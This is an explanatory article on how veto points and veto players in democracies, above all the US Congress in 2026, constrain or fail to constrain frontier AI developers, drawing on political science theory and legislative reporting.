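# Domestic institutional constraints on frontier AI development in democracies

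## Veto points, and what frontier AI developers need consent for

Frontier artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. These are large general-purpose systems that write text and software, work on problems in mathematics and science, and carry out long tasks on a computer. Most are built by private companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, known as frontier developers. Statutes that single out these companies define them by the computing power they use in training, their training costs or their revenue.

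The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom do not require a frontier developer to hold a general licence before it trains a model. The developer does need land, electricity, chips, enough legal certainty to invest, and customers it may lawfully serve. In a democracy, legislatures, state governments, regulators, courts, town councils, and voters in elections or referendums can block, delay or attach conditions to several of these. Such powers are domestic institutional constraints, which differ from treaties and from the safety policies that companies write for themselves and can rewrite.

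Political scientists studied such powers long before frontier models existed, mostly to explain why some democracies reform health insurance or budgets easily and others hardly at all. Two of their concepts, the veto point and the veto player, apply to AI with little change. Using them requires knowing which steps in developing a model require someone's consent.

### From chips to customers

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips. American companies such as Nvidia design these chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of them. The developer, or a cloud company that rents computing power to it, installs them in data centres that can draw hundreds of megawatts of electricity. During training, software adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numerical parameters, until the model predicts text well. Further rounds of training make outputs that complete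 tasks correctly more likely.

The company's own staff then usually use the finished model for some time, often to work on the software and experiments that lead to the next model. The developer can release the model to the public as an online service, which it can later switch off, or publish the weights for download, after which nobody can recall the copies. Finally, customers such as hospitals and banks build the model into their own products and decisions.

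The table below shows roughly what frontier AI developers needed consent for in October 2026. A stage needs consent if it cannot lawfully go ahead until someone with public authority has agreed to it.

| Stage | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | None to buy for use at home; a Commerce Department licence to export advanced chips to some countries | None to buy; US export rules apply to the seller | None to buy; US export rules apply to the seller |
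| Site and power | City or county for zoning; state agencies for air, water and utilities; the utility or grid operator for the connection | Planning and environmental authorities under national law; the grid operator | The local planning authority, or a minister who takes over the decision; environmental regulators; the network operator |
| Training | None | None; the developer must notify the European Commission once computing power passes a legal threshold | None |
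| Internal use | None; large developers must send California summaries of certain risk assessments | None | None |
| Release | None; federal testing is voluntary | No prior approval; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model afterwards | None; government testing is voluntary |
| Use by customers | None in general; sector approval for some products, such as medical devices | None for most uses; outside certification for some products, such as many medical devices; a ban on a few uses | None in general; sector approval for some products, such as medical devices |

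The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British government's AI Security Institute run the voluntary tests. Developers can legally decline them.

Frontier AI developers mostly need consent for physical infrastructure, before training begins. They need none for the training that produces a new capability, so a developer that already has its chips, building and power contract can train a much stronger model than its last one without asking any public body. The earlier reviews also cover matters other than the model's capabilities. A county board hearing a zoning application, for example, considers noise, water, traffic and land use, and has no particular competence to judge what the model will be able to do.

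The activities in the table also differ in their default rule, which determines what happens if no institution acts. A developer usually needs approval before building on a site, but may train and release a model until an institution forbids it.

### Veto points and veto players

The concept of a veto point owes much to Immergut's (1990) *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, which examined why Sweden, France and Switzerland ended up with such different health systems although their politicians had proposed similar reforms. In 1929 all three governments only subsidised voluntary insurance. By 1970 Sweden had national health insurance, controls on doctors' fees and hospital doctors on state salaries. France had national insurance and fee controls, while Swiss politicians had repeatedly failed to enact national insurance.

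Leading private doctors fought the reforms in Sweden, France and Switzerland, and the results were the opposite of what the usual measures of a profession's strength would predict. Swedish doctors were the scarcest, with 1,120 inhabitants per doctor in 1959 against 940 in France and 710 in Switzerland. Over 90 per cent of them belonged to a single association, yet they lost the most. The Swiss profession won the largest concessions and never went on strike.

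Immergut's explanation was the series of stages a bill had to pass. A political decision needs agreement at several points, in the executive, the parliament and sometimes the electorate. A veto point is a stage at which representatives or voters can overturn an earlier decision. In Sweden a disciplined majority backed the government, so cabinet decisions were close to final. In the French Fourth Republic (1946 to 1958) governments had no stable majority, and doctors with allies in parliament could win concessions there. In Switzerland opponents could force a referendum on a law that parliament had passed.

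Immergut concluded from the Swiss health insurance reform of the early 1960s that the threat of a referendum counted for more than professional standing. Chiropractors, whom the medical association did not recognise, collected nearly 400,000 signatures for a petition that asked insurers to cover their treatments. Parliament agreed to this over the doctors' protests, but it also gave the doctors their preferred fee system. The sickness funds got little, and they dropped the idea of a referendum because they could find no party or union to join them.

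Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, focused on actors rather than the stages Immergut examined. He defined a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change existing policy. Some veto players are institutional, meaning that a constitution names them, such as the US president, the House of Representatives and the Senate. Others are partisan, such as the parties in a coalition government. Tsebelis argued that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move further apart, and as each becomes more internally united. Internal unity matters because a divided body is easier to satisfy, since more than one proposal can find a majority inside it.

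A veto point can exist without anyone in a position to use it who wants to. Sweden's upper house had the formal power to block legislation, and conservatives had long used it to do so. Once the Social Democrats held both chambers, the upper house no longer blocked anything, because the same party decided at each stage.

"Veto" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. A veto holder can block a proposal by refusing consent, whatever everyone else wants. Influence is the ability to change what a veto holder wants or fears. The Swiss medical association had influence. It raised about a million francs and hired a public relations firm, but its leverage came from a referendum in which other people would vote. Lobbying by AI companies, and by groups that want to restrain them, is also influence.

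Oversight is a right to inspect and ask questions. A legislative committee exercises it when it questions a chief executive, as does the European Commission when it receives notice of a large training run. CAISI's position is weaker because its access depends on developers' agreement. Information from any of these bodies can lead others to act, but holding a hearing or receiving a notice does not give a body the power to refuse consent.

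Delay is harder to separate from a veto. In *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (2013), an essay in *The American Interest*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama retold the case of Oakland harbour in California. In the 1970s the port planned to dredge the harbour for larger container ships. The plan needed approval from the Army Corps of Engineers, the Environmental Protection Agency, two federal wildlife and fisheries agencies and their state counterparts, and opponents went to court to challenge one scheme after another for disposing of the dredged material. A final plan emerged in 1994, at many times the original cost estimate. Nobody had vetoed the dredging, but it came some two decades late.

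A delay becomes a veto when the applicant's money runs out or when a legislature's term ends with a bill unfinished. The Dispatch's *San Francisco, the Vetocracy by the Bay* tells of Jason Yu, who wanted to open a dessert shop half a block from an existing ice cream business. That business's owners prompted a public review, and Yu gave up after 22 months. The article also describes three lawsuits against a new University of California hospital building, which slowed the project but did not stop it. The powers in the two cases were alike, but the university could afford to wait. Frontier developers have plenty of money, but the chips they buy lose value as newer ones appear, so delay costs them more than it costs most builders. It therefore makes sense to count as a veto point any stage at which an institution can stop or delay a decision, and then to ask in each case which of the two it did.

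### Presidential, parliamentary and federal systems

The number of veto players in a country depends on its constitution and its last election. In a presidential system, voters choose the executive and the legislature separately. A US bill needs the approval of both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. In a parliamentary system, the government stays in office only while parliament supports or tolerates it, so it can usually count on votes for its bills. Tsebelis counts a single veto player when one disciplined party holds a majority, as often happens in Britain, and counts each governing party in a coalition.

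A federal constitution reserves some powers to states or provinces and often represents them in a second national chamber, which adds a veto player to national law-making. The reserved powers, by contrast, let a state legislate alone while the national legislature is deadlocked, at least until federal law displaces state law (preemption).

Because these features combine, a country's regime type and party system predict less than one might expect. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) compares four countries. The United States is presidential, while Britain, Italy and Greece are parliamentary. Classifying them by party system instead puts the United States with Britain, and Italy with Greece. Tsebelis found it more useful to group them by their number of veto players. Italy and the United States had many, so large policy changes should be difficult there, while Britain and Greece each had one and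 could change policy quickly. He analysed the European Union, which fits no standard type, in the same way, as a system in which two or three bodies must agree: the Council of Ministers, the European Parliament and, most of the time, the European Commission.

British civil servants draw up the budget under instructions from ministers, and according to Fukuyama's essay in The American Interest, the House of Commons usually approves it in one vote within a week or two. In the United States, the president's budget is largely a statement of wishes. Congressional committees rework it for months, and the result reflects deals with individual members. Similarly, a British government that wanted a law giving it power to halt an AI model would need to keep its own party's support, while an American president would need the approval of two chambers, either of which the other party might control.

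The number of veto points can change with or without constitutional reform. Sweden's Social Democrats won an election in 1932 and allied with the Farmers' Party, after which, as Immergut describes, institutions that conservatives had designed to block popular change began to speed it. In France, the constitution of 1958 let the executive bypass parliament, and the doctors lost their veto. In 1948 the Swedish government had the seats to put all doctors on state salaries, but it withdrew the plan before an election, under pressure from a hostile press campaign. Voters can be a veto point even without a referendum, but only when a government expects to lose votes it needs.

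### Why a veto protects the default rule

A veto holder can stop a change but cannot choose the outcome, which is whatever would have applied without an agreement. Tsebelis generally called this the "status quo", but he remarked that "default solution" is more appropriate, because failure to agree does not always leave things as they were. For example, an appropriation (a legislature's grant of public money for a stated purpose and period) runs out if no new one is agreed. In most law-making, though, the default is the status quo. His 2002 book cites a study by Herbert Doering of 541 bills in eighteen Western European countries between 1981 and 1991, in which parliament's final vote was between the bill and the status quo 73 per cent of the time.

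Suppose that policy on frontier AI ranges in strictness from 0 (no restrictions) to 10 (a complete ban), and that three veto players prefer 6, 4 and 1. A player who prefers *p* accepts a proposal *x* if and only if it is no further from *p* than the existing policy *q* is, which means |*x* − *p*| ≤ |*q* − *p*|.

| Existing policy | Player at 6 accepts | Player at 4 accepts | Player at 1 accepts | All three accept |
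|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| 3 | 3 to 9 | 3 to 5 | 0 to 3 | 3 only |
| 8 | 4 to 8 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 8 | 4 to 8 |

If there are no restrictions to begin with, the three cannot agree on anything stricter than 2, although two of them would like 4 or more. If the existing policy is 8, they cannot agree on anything looser than 4, although one of them would like 1. The same people, preferences and voting rule therefore protect free development in the first case and restriction in the second.

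Political scientists call the last column the winset, the set of policies that can replace the existing one. When the existing policy lies anywhere from 1 to 6, the winset contains only that policy, because any move would take policy away from the player at one end or the other. Removing the player at 4 leaves the last column unchanged. Tsebelis says the other two players have "absorbed" it. Counting veto players is therefore not enough to show how hard policy is to change, because a new committee or agency whose views lie between those of the existing players does not make change any harder.

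Within these limits, the outcome depends on who writes the proposal. If policy starts at 0, the player at 1 would propose 1, while either of the others would propose 2, the strictest policy that can pass. If it starts at 8, the player at 6 would propose 6 and the others would propose 4. Tsebelis calls the author of such a take-it-or-leave-it proposal an agenda setter, and argues in *Veto Players* that the position gives less influence as the winset gets smaller, and none when nothing can pass.

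Legislators can also set the default in advance with a sunset clause, which shifts the veto from those who want the rule to those who do not. Suppose the three players have agreed on a policy of 8, and the law expires after three years. On the expiry date the alternative to agreement is 0, so they can renew only something between 0 and 2. Without the sunset clause, they would have been negotiating between 4 and 8.

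Some economists had argued that governments with several veto players run larger budget deficits. Tsebelis replied that many veto players tend to keep deficits at whatever level a country is used to, which was high in Italy and low in Switzerland and Germany.

American government has many veto points that affect frontier AI developers. Those in Congress mostly protect developers from new duties, while those in counties and state agencies mostly obstruct their projects. This is because Congress decides on rules and local bodies decide on projects, and inaction often has opposite effects in the two cases. A bill on frontier models doesn't bind developers if Congress never votes on it, but a developer that needs a county board's approval for a data centre can't build until the board votes, unless the law treats silence as approval.

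### Objections to the theory

Veto player analysis depends on knowing what the players want, but nobody can observe preferences directly. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, reviewed the research and found that scholars often inferred preferences from the behaviour they meant to explain. If a senator votes against an AI bill, and an analyst concludes from the vote that the senator preferred weak regulation and therefore vetoed the bill, the explanation is circular. Analysts have similar freedom in deciding who counts as a veto player. When a strong British government unexpectedly made concessions on pension reform, one author treated the cabinet as several separate players, which made the concessions fit the theory. Ganghof suspected that ministers might instead have learned more about the costs of their plan.

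He also complained that researchers treat unlike things as equivalent. One well-known index of constitutional obstacles added up veto points as if the seventh in a country had the same effect as the first. It also gave double weight to strong forms of federalism and two-chamber parliaments, which raised the scores of the United States and Switzerland, the two cases that best fitted the argument it was used to support.

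These criticisms weaken statistical comparisons more than they weaken the core logic, which Ganghof himself described as plain common sense. He proposed that researchers give evidence for each preference they attribute to a political actor. For AI, that means relying where possible on what legislators and officials committed to before the vote in question, and treating any prediction about what they will accept as no more reliable than that record.

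The worked example also assumes that all policies lie on one scale, whereas real bargaining covers several subjects at once. A senator who cares little about AI but a great deal about a military base may trade a vote on AI for support on the base. Tsebelis's general results assume that players make no such side payments and weigh all dimensions equally. Ganghof noted that without these assumptions even many veto players could easily agree, so long as they cared about different things. Attaching a deadlocked issue to a larger bill can therefore end the deadlock, and the number of veto players alone is not enough to predict when this will happen.

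Another objection is that executives often act without waiting for legislation. King (2025), in *Governing by Decree*, argues that Donald Trump has asserted exceptional executive power in his two terms and diluted Congress's part in governing, in part through his extensive use of executive orders. A model with three veto players in Washington seems too simple if one of them can act alone. The theory can account for some of this. Where a president may lawfully act alone, there is one veto player, and Tsebelis worked out that policy then follows that person's preference and changes again when someone else takes office. In the example, a president at 6 could set policy at 6 by order, and a successor at 1 could reduce it to 1 on the first day. A president can direct federal agencies and purchasing by order, but needs Congress for new money and for most new duties on private companies. The objection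 is stronger where a president exceeds the law and neither Congress nor the courts react, because the formal list of veto players then no longer describes who decides.

Crises also complicate the theory because they change what people want, and veto player analysis has to hold preferences fixed, at least for a while. Otherwise, as Ganghof pointed out, an observer couldn't tell whether a player accepted a proposal because it lacked power or because it changed its mind. Suppose that an AI system causes a disaster and the player at 1 moves to 5. Starting from 0, the three players can now agree on anything up to 8, where before they could agree only on changes up to 2. If the disaster instead moves the player at 4 to 6 and the player at 1 stays put, the limit is still 2, however strong the demand for action. The theory therefore doesn't predict crises or their effect on opinion, but it does identify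 whose opinion has to change. In the United States, that is probably the least willing actor whose consent is still necessary, which is a more demanding condition than a shift in average opinion.

### "Vetocracy"

Fukuyama thinks the United States has too many vetoes. His American Interest essay defines "vetocracy" as the process by which American checks and balances make it extremely difficult to reach collective decisions on the basis of electoral majorities. He attributes it to polarisation as well as the constitution. For most of the twentieth century, the two parties overlapped enough to cooperate, and the same institutions produced major laws. Once the parties were polarised and evenly matched, the checks became a means of obstruction. In the budget crisis of October 2013, one wing of one party was able to threaten the working of the whole government.

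In his account, two other features make matters worse. Congress distrusts the bureaucracy and leaves much enforcement to private lawsuits, so a party that loses a vote can continue the fight in court. Every additional veto point also gives organised interests another place to apply pressure. The number of registered lobbying firms in Washington rose from 175 in 1971 to 2,500 ten years later. His example is finance. Many federal agencies and congressional committees shared responsibility for the banks, and the industry easily exploited these divisions to bring about deregulation in the late 1990s. Restoring the rules after the 2008 crash proved much harder. That precedent is discouraging for anyone who hopes to regulate AI after a disaster rather than before one.

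Writing for The Dispatch, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that Fukuyama had applied the idea of vetocracy too narrowly. He sees the same problem in federal agencies, state legislatures and city permit offices. He distinguished vetocracy from red tape, arguing that rules regulating conduct should be judged on their merits, whereas vetocracy is the needless delay that arises when a competitor, a neighbour or a slow office can stop a beneficial project. The distinction is less clear than he suggests, because people disagree about which projects are beneficial, and a resident who opposes a data centre will not regard the delay as needless. Rinehart conceded that projects with large effects on people's lives deserve public input, and that listening to local people increases trust in government.

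Political scientists usually take no side on whether stable policy is good. Tsebelis takes none, because people who dislike the existing policy will want a system that can change it fast and people who like it will want the opposite. He doubts that a consensus on the right speed is even possible. In AI, a developer may welcome deadlock in Congress and resent it in the county planning office, while a campaigner against data centres may feel the reverse. Calling the whole system a vetocracy obscures this difference, since a veto in Congress can block new regulation while one in the planning office can block construction.

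Other critics defend the vetoes directly. In *The Check and Balances Are Working as Intended*, Heller found Fukuyama's claim of paralysis unconvincing, though he granted that an autonomous state has great advantages in getting things done. Events since then have strengthened the defence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a twenty-year pattern in which elected leaders gradually dismantle democracy by centralising power and weakening the bodies that check them, and sees clear signs of it in Trump's second term. In Gultasli's interview *Professor Galston*, William Galston of the Brookings Institution says that federalism and litigation are among the things that slow this process in the United States. If they are right, a reform that removed vetoes to regulate AI faster would also remove protection against a president who wanted to use AI, or the power to regulate it, against opponents.

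Fukuyama has accepted part of this. According to the summary of a later essay on The American Interest's site, checks and balances had turned back some of Trump's worst instincts, but vetocracy posed other problems in the long run. He had already warned in 2013 that when presidential systems respond to deadlock with new executive powers, they often create as many problems as they solve. He wanted a more capable civil service and more coherent legislation, but expected neither without a systemic crisis.

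Some designs fall between the extremes. Tsebelis reports a proposal by the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman for a parliamentary government with a senate that can veto some of the time, and for referendums that one government calls and a later one holds. An emergency halt order for AI, which would require a developer to stop training, running or offering a model because of an imminent serious danger, could also take a middle course. One official could issue it at once, and the legislature would decide afterwards whether it lasts. The drafter would still have to choose a default. If the order lapses unless the legislature confirms it, any veto player who favours the developer can end it by doing nothing. If it stands until the legislature repeals it, inaction by any veto player who favours restriction is enough to keep it in force.

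## How a bill on frontier AI passes or dies in the US Congress

A bill creating a general power to halt AI models would have to pass the House of Representatives (435 members) and the Senate (100 members) in identical words within the same two-year Congress. The Congress elected in 2024 ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce the text in the next Congress, but the committees have to start over.

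The most ambitious attempt in that Congress was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published it on 4 June 2026 as a 269-page discussion draft, a text released for comment before it is introduced as a bill. Two more members of each party joined them. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, and would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

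The draft immediately lost support over its preemption clause. In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Hendrix (2026) reports that the co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". One of them, Ted Lieu, had co-led the bipartisan House task force on AI with Obernolte. Two technology trade associations supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, was among the critics of preemption. Trahan told Hendrix that she would accept preemption only in return for the strongest possible federal standard, and that the expiry date would force Congress to revisit the law. Like any sunset clause, the expiry date would also let opponents end the rule by blocking an extension.

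### Committees

In the House, the Speaker refers each bill to every committee whose subject it touches. A committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing or a markup, the meeting where members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full House. If the chair does neither, the bill usually goes no further. The main way around a chair is a discharge petition, which needs signatures from 218 members, a majority of the House. Members of the majority party who sign one defy their own leaders.

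A broad bill faces this veto in several committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that one draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if its authors had not split it up, because it covered subjects ranging from teacher training to cybersecurity.

Accounts of the result conflict. Saxena writes that the draft became 11 bills, each sent to the committee responsible for its subject, but also that 11 bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, with the safety bill separate from them. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the committee approved ten bills on 25 June. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, also counted ten in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Another AI bill, on international technical standards, appears in the House Science Committee's *Full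 Committee Markup of H.R. 3168, H.R. 8437, and H.R. 9326* (2026), the agenda for a meeting on 21 July. Adding that bill to the ten would explain both Saxena's count of 11 and the July date. This is an inference, because the agenda records no vote and some of the ten may not have come from the draft. In these accounts, House Science is the only committee reported to have cleared any part of the package.

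| Bill | House committee | Last known step |
|---|---|---|
| Putting CAISI into law | Science | Approved unanimously, 25 June |
| Putting the National AI Research Resource, a shared computing facility for academics, into law | Science | Approved 29–0, 25 June |
| Eight others, on subjects such as AI education, training data and the tracking of AI flaws | Science | Approved, 25 June |
| USA Act, on international technical standards | Science | On the agenda for 21 July |
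| FRONTIER Act, on safety duties for frontier developers | Energy and Commerce, and also Science | Introduced 23 July; no hearing by mid-September; Trahan rewriting it in November |

None of these had reached the House floor by 17 September.

The bills that cleared committee mostly fund research, support education or set up voluntary programmes. The binding duties are in the FRONTIER Act, which the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes as a product of the same framework. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two committees, with the Speaker to decide later how long each could keep it. Splitting the draft let the easier parts advance without the binding duties, but it also undid the bargain, since a member who wanted the research money no longer had to accept the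 safety rules to get it. Obernolte hoped to recombine the bills for a floor vote in December.

The committee voted unanimously for the CAISI bill but did not settle the centre's budget. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, which Obernolte called insufficient. He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, saying the right figure would be clearer before a floor vote. The committee's chair, Brian Babin, also favoured more money but did not want the number to endanger the bill. An authorisation only permits spending. Congress must still appropriate the money each year, which gives opponents an annual chance to block it. For fiscal 2026, Congress appropriated up to $10 million.

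A committee majority can also prevent votes on amendments. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted to amend a bill on measuring data centres' energy and water use so that it also covered the effects on surrounding communities. She said the majority threatened to withdraw the bill if she offered the amendment, and she did not offer it. Babin replied that he encourages debate but that nobody should assume an amendment will be considered.

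### The dispute over a new committee

Because AI falls under so many committees, several Democrats proposed a dedicated one. On 9 September, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Senate's leaders for a select committee, which is one set up for a particular subject. Senator Ben Ray Luján did the same on 24 September. Luján argued that Congress did not lack interest in AI, but that AI cut across committees responsible for subjects from biotechnology to financial markets (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

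The proposal for a select committee on AI became an issue in the Senate Democrats' leadership election after the party won both chambers in November. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Senator John Hickenlooper withheld his endorsement while pressing both candidates for a plan. The challenger, Chris Van Hollen, supported a joint House-Senate committee. Ron Wyden, the incoming chair of the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics first. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, said that taking the issue away from his committee and others "makes no sense". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming Democratic committee leaders in the House were lobbying against a select panel to protect their own jurisdictions. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer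 as leader on 1 December. He had not said where he stood on the proposal.

Creating a new committee takes a vote of the chamber, which committee chairs cannot veto. But chairs have influence in the majority party and a reason to use it against a committee with sole charge of AI bills, which would take away their power to stall those bills. Luján and Van Hollen both avoided this conflict by promising that the new body would complement existing committees. Such a committee could build expertise and hold hearings, but a bill would still need the consent of the same chairs.

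The Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* notes that earlier working groups and new committees on AI produced little more than basic proposals and road maps. That record is evidence against setting up another advisory panel, but weaker evidence against a committee that could send its own bills to the floor.

### Floor time and the 60-vote threshold

A bill that leaves committee still needs a place on the floor schedule. In the House, the majority leadership, headed by the Speaker, controls that schedule. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena in September that he had not yet seen a serious AI bill reach the floor. He and 106 other Democrats had just written to Speaker Mike Johnson asking him to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards, but the letter had no procedural force, and the minority cannot put a bill on the schedule.

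In the Senate, the majority leader decides which bills to bring to the floor. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bipartisan antitrust bill aimed at large technology platforms, did not receive a floor vote in 2022, although the Judiciary Committee had approved it. IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* reports that Van Hollen cited this case in support of a rule change proposed by Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Republican. The change would weaken the leader's control over the schedule by giving qualifying bipartisan bills approved by a committee faster consideration on the floor. Those bills would need two-thirds of the vote to pass, a higher threshold than the Senate now requires.

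That threshold comes from the Senate's rules on debate. Senators can debate most bills indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 vote for cloture, which ends debate. The Senate can also need a cloture vote to take up a bill. On 14 July 2026, a motion to begin debate on the annual defence bill failed because it received only 50 votes, with 46 against. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* attributes Schumer's opposition to the president's military actions involving Iran and the size of the budget. Neither reason concerned AI, but the failed vote also delayed the bill's AI provisions.

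The 60-vote threshold for ending debate is a Senate rule, so a simple majority can get around it by voting to reinterpret the rules, as majorities of both parties have done for nominations. Senators in the majority have kept it for legislation partly because they expect to be in the minority again.

### Agreement between the chambers and the president's veto

Both chambers must pass the same text. If their versions differ, either one chamber accepts the other's version, or negotiators write a compromise and both vote again. On 1 December, for example, the House passed the Senate's version of a bill to speed up permits for pipelines and other energy infrastructure. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *House Passes Permitting Reforms to Lower Costs and Unleash American Energy* (2026), the committee's chair called the bill "not perfect" but a bipartisan compromise.

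The House and Senate had no comparable pair of frontier AI bills to reconcile. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists a Senate bill by Mark Warner on testing models before deployment and a House bill by Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran on shutting them down. By autumn, Senator Amy Klobuchar was working on a bill about nuclear and biological threats enabled by AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence). On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported no clear consensus on which ideas might get into a final law, or on whether it should preempt state rules.

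A bill passed by both chambers goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If he does neither, it becomes law, unless Congress's adjournment prevents him from returning it, in which case it dies. Overriding an ordinary veto requires two-thirds of those voting in each chamber.

On 1 December, Lau and colleagues put the Congress that sits from January 2027 at 56 Democrats to 44 Republicans in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, which leaves three House seats unaccounted for. The table assumes that every member votes and that every Democrat votes for the bill.

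| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate after debate | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

If Democrats took all three remaining House seats, they would need 28 House Republicans instead of 31 to override a veto. Absences lower the number of votes needed for an override, but cloture takes 60 votes however many senators turn up. If only 96 senators voted, as in July, 64 could override.

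A bill the president is willing to sign thus needs the votes of four Republican senators. A bill he vetoes needs eleven, plus 31 Republicans in the House. To sustain a veto, the president needs only 34 senators or 146 representatives. If he is determined to veto a bill, the 60-vote rule hardly matters, because any coalition large enough to override him is also large enough to end debate. Abolishing the rule would therefore help Democrats only with bills he might sign.

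Donald Trump's position on such a bill is hard to predict. According to AP, he resists anything that might slow the industry and prefers companies to police themselves, but the Hindustan Times reports that he has also said he favours "kill switches" for dangerous systems. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to AP that Democrats match their proposals to the White House's legislative framework of March, which covers child protection and electricity costs, among other things. Trump might sign a bill that did so, but the framework's aims, as listed by AP, do not include controlling catastrophic risk. Cruz said he hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk, but did not commit to a particular text.

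The election has already changed the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. The new version would preempt only state laws less strict than its own rules, whereas the draft would also have preempted stricter ones. It would also add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats can pass such a bill in the House without Obernolte, but they would still need four Republican votes in the Senate, which would be harder to win without the bill's Republican author.

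### Budget reconciliation

Reconciliation limits Senate debate on budget bills, so they can pass with a simple majority. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution, which instructs committees to write changes to spending or taxes and is not signed by the president. In July 2026 the House passed a blueprint for a third reconciliation bill in this Congress, with another $60 billion for defence, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA*.

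The Byrd rule limits what can pass at the lower threshold. Any senator can object to a provision that has no effect on the budget, or whose effect on it is merely incidental to the provision's purpose, and keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. Congress could use reconciliation to fund CAISI for several years or to tax computing power. A duty to test models before release would probably fail, even with fines attached, because the revenue would be incidental to its purpose. Drafters can try to make compliance with a rule a condition of receiving federal money. Republicans did this in 2025 with a moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate struck out by 99 votes to 1.

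From January the Democrats will control the reconciliation procedure. They could use it to pass budget measures without the votes of four Republican senators, but the president can veto a reconciliation bill like any other.

### Chip controls in the defence bill

Congress usually passes certain bills every year because failure would cause immediate problems. One is the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy and renews expiring authorities, including those for some military bonuses. Congress has passed a version every year for more than six decades. A provision in the bill doesn't need its own floor time or cloture vote, and a member who dislikes the provision must decide whether to oppose the whole bill.

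The defence bill otherwise follows the normal path. The House Armed Services Committee approved the fiscal 2027 bill by 44 votes to 12 at a 14-hour meeting on 4 June (MeriTalk, *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). The House passed it on 22 July, by 219 to 206 according to MeriTalk or 216 to 212 according to Defense Daily. The bill contains a programme for reporting AI incidents, but only within the Defense Department. The equivalent for private developers was in the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced on 23 July and was still waiting for a hearing in September. By mid-October, only a committee had approved the Senate's version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

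Chip exports entered the negotiations late. The Trump administration had agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which are used to train and run AI models, to approved Chinese customers. In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. He resigned, and the board reinstated him after Trump lobbied its members. Lau and colleagues report that the episode strengthened a push in both parties to add language from four bills to the defence act. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would in its revised form permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding chip restrictions. On 1 December lawmakers were still circulating revised wording, and it was unclear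 whether any of it would reach the final text.

The case shows why sponsors like this route. A ban would reverse a decision the president had already made and remove his power to make it. He could easily veto a ban passed as a separate bill, but to block one in the defence act he would have to veto the whole act. Trump vetoed the defence act in December 2020, partly because it would not repeal a law protecting internet platforms from lawsuits, and Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate.

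But a provision in a larger bill can also fail because of opposition to the rest of that bill, as the failed cloture vote in July showed. There is also limited room for additions. Party leaders and a few committee chairs settle the final text in private, and any of them may drop a provision that threatens the rest. Restrictions on sales to China fit easily in a defence bill, but a requirement that American companies submit their models for audit would be harder to justify there and more likely to divide the negotiators.

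### Hearings and subpoenas

Congressional committees can also investigate, although an investigation, like other oversight, does not stop anything by itself. Committees can demand documents and testimony by subpoena, a legally binding order, and the full chamber can hold anyone who refuses in contempt. The Justice Department then decides whether to prosecute.

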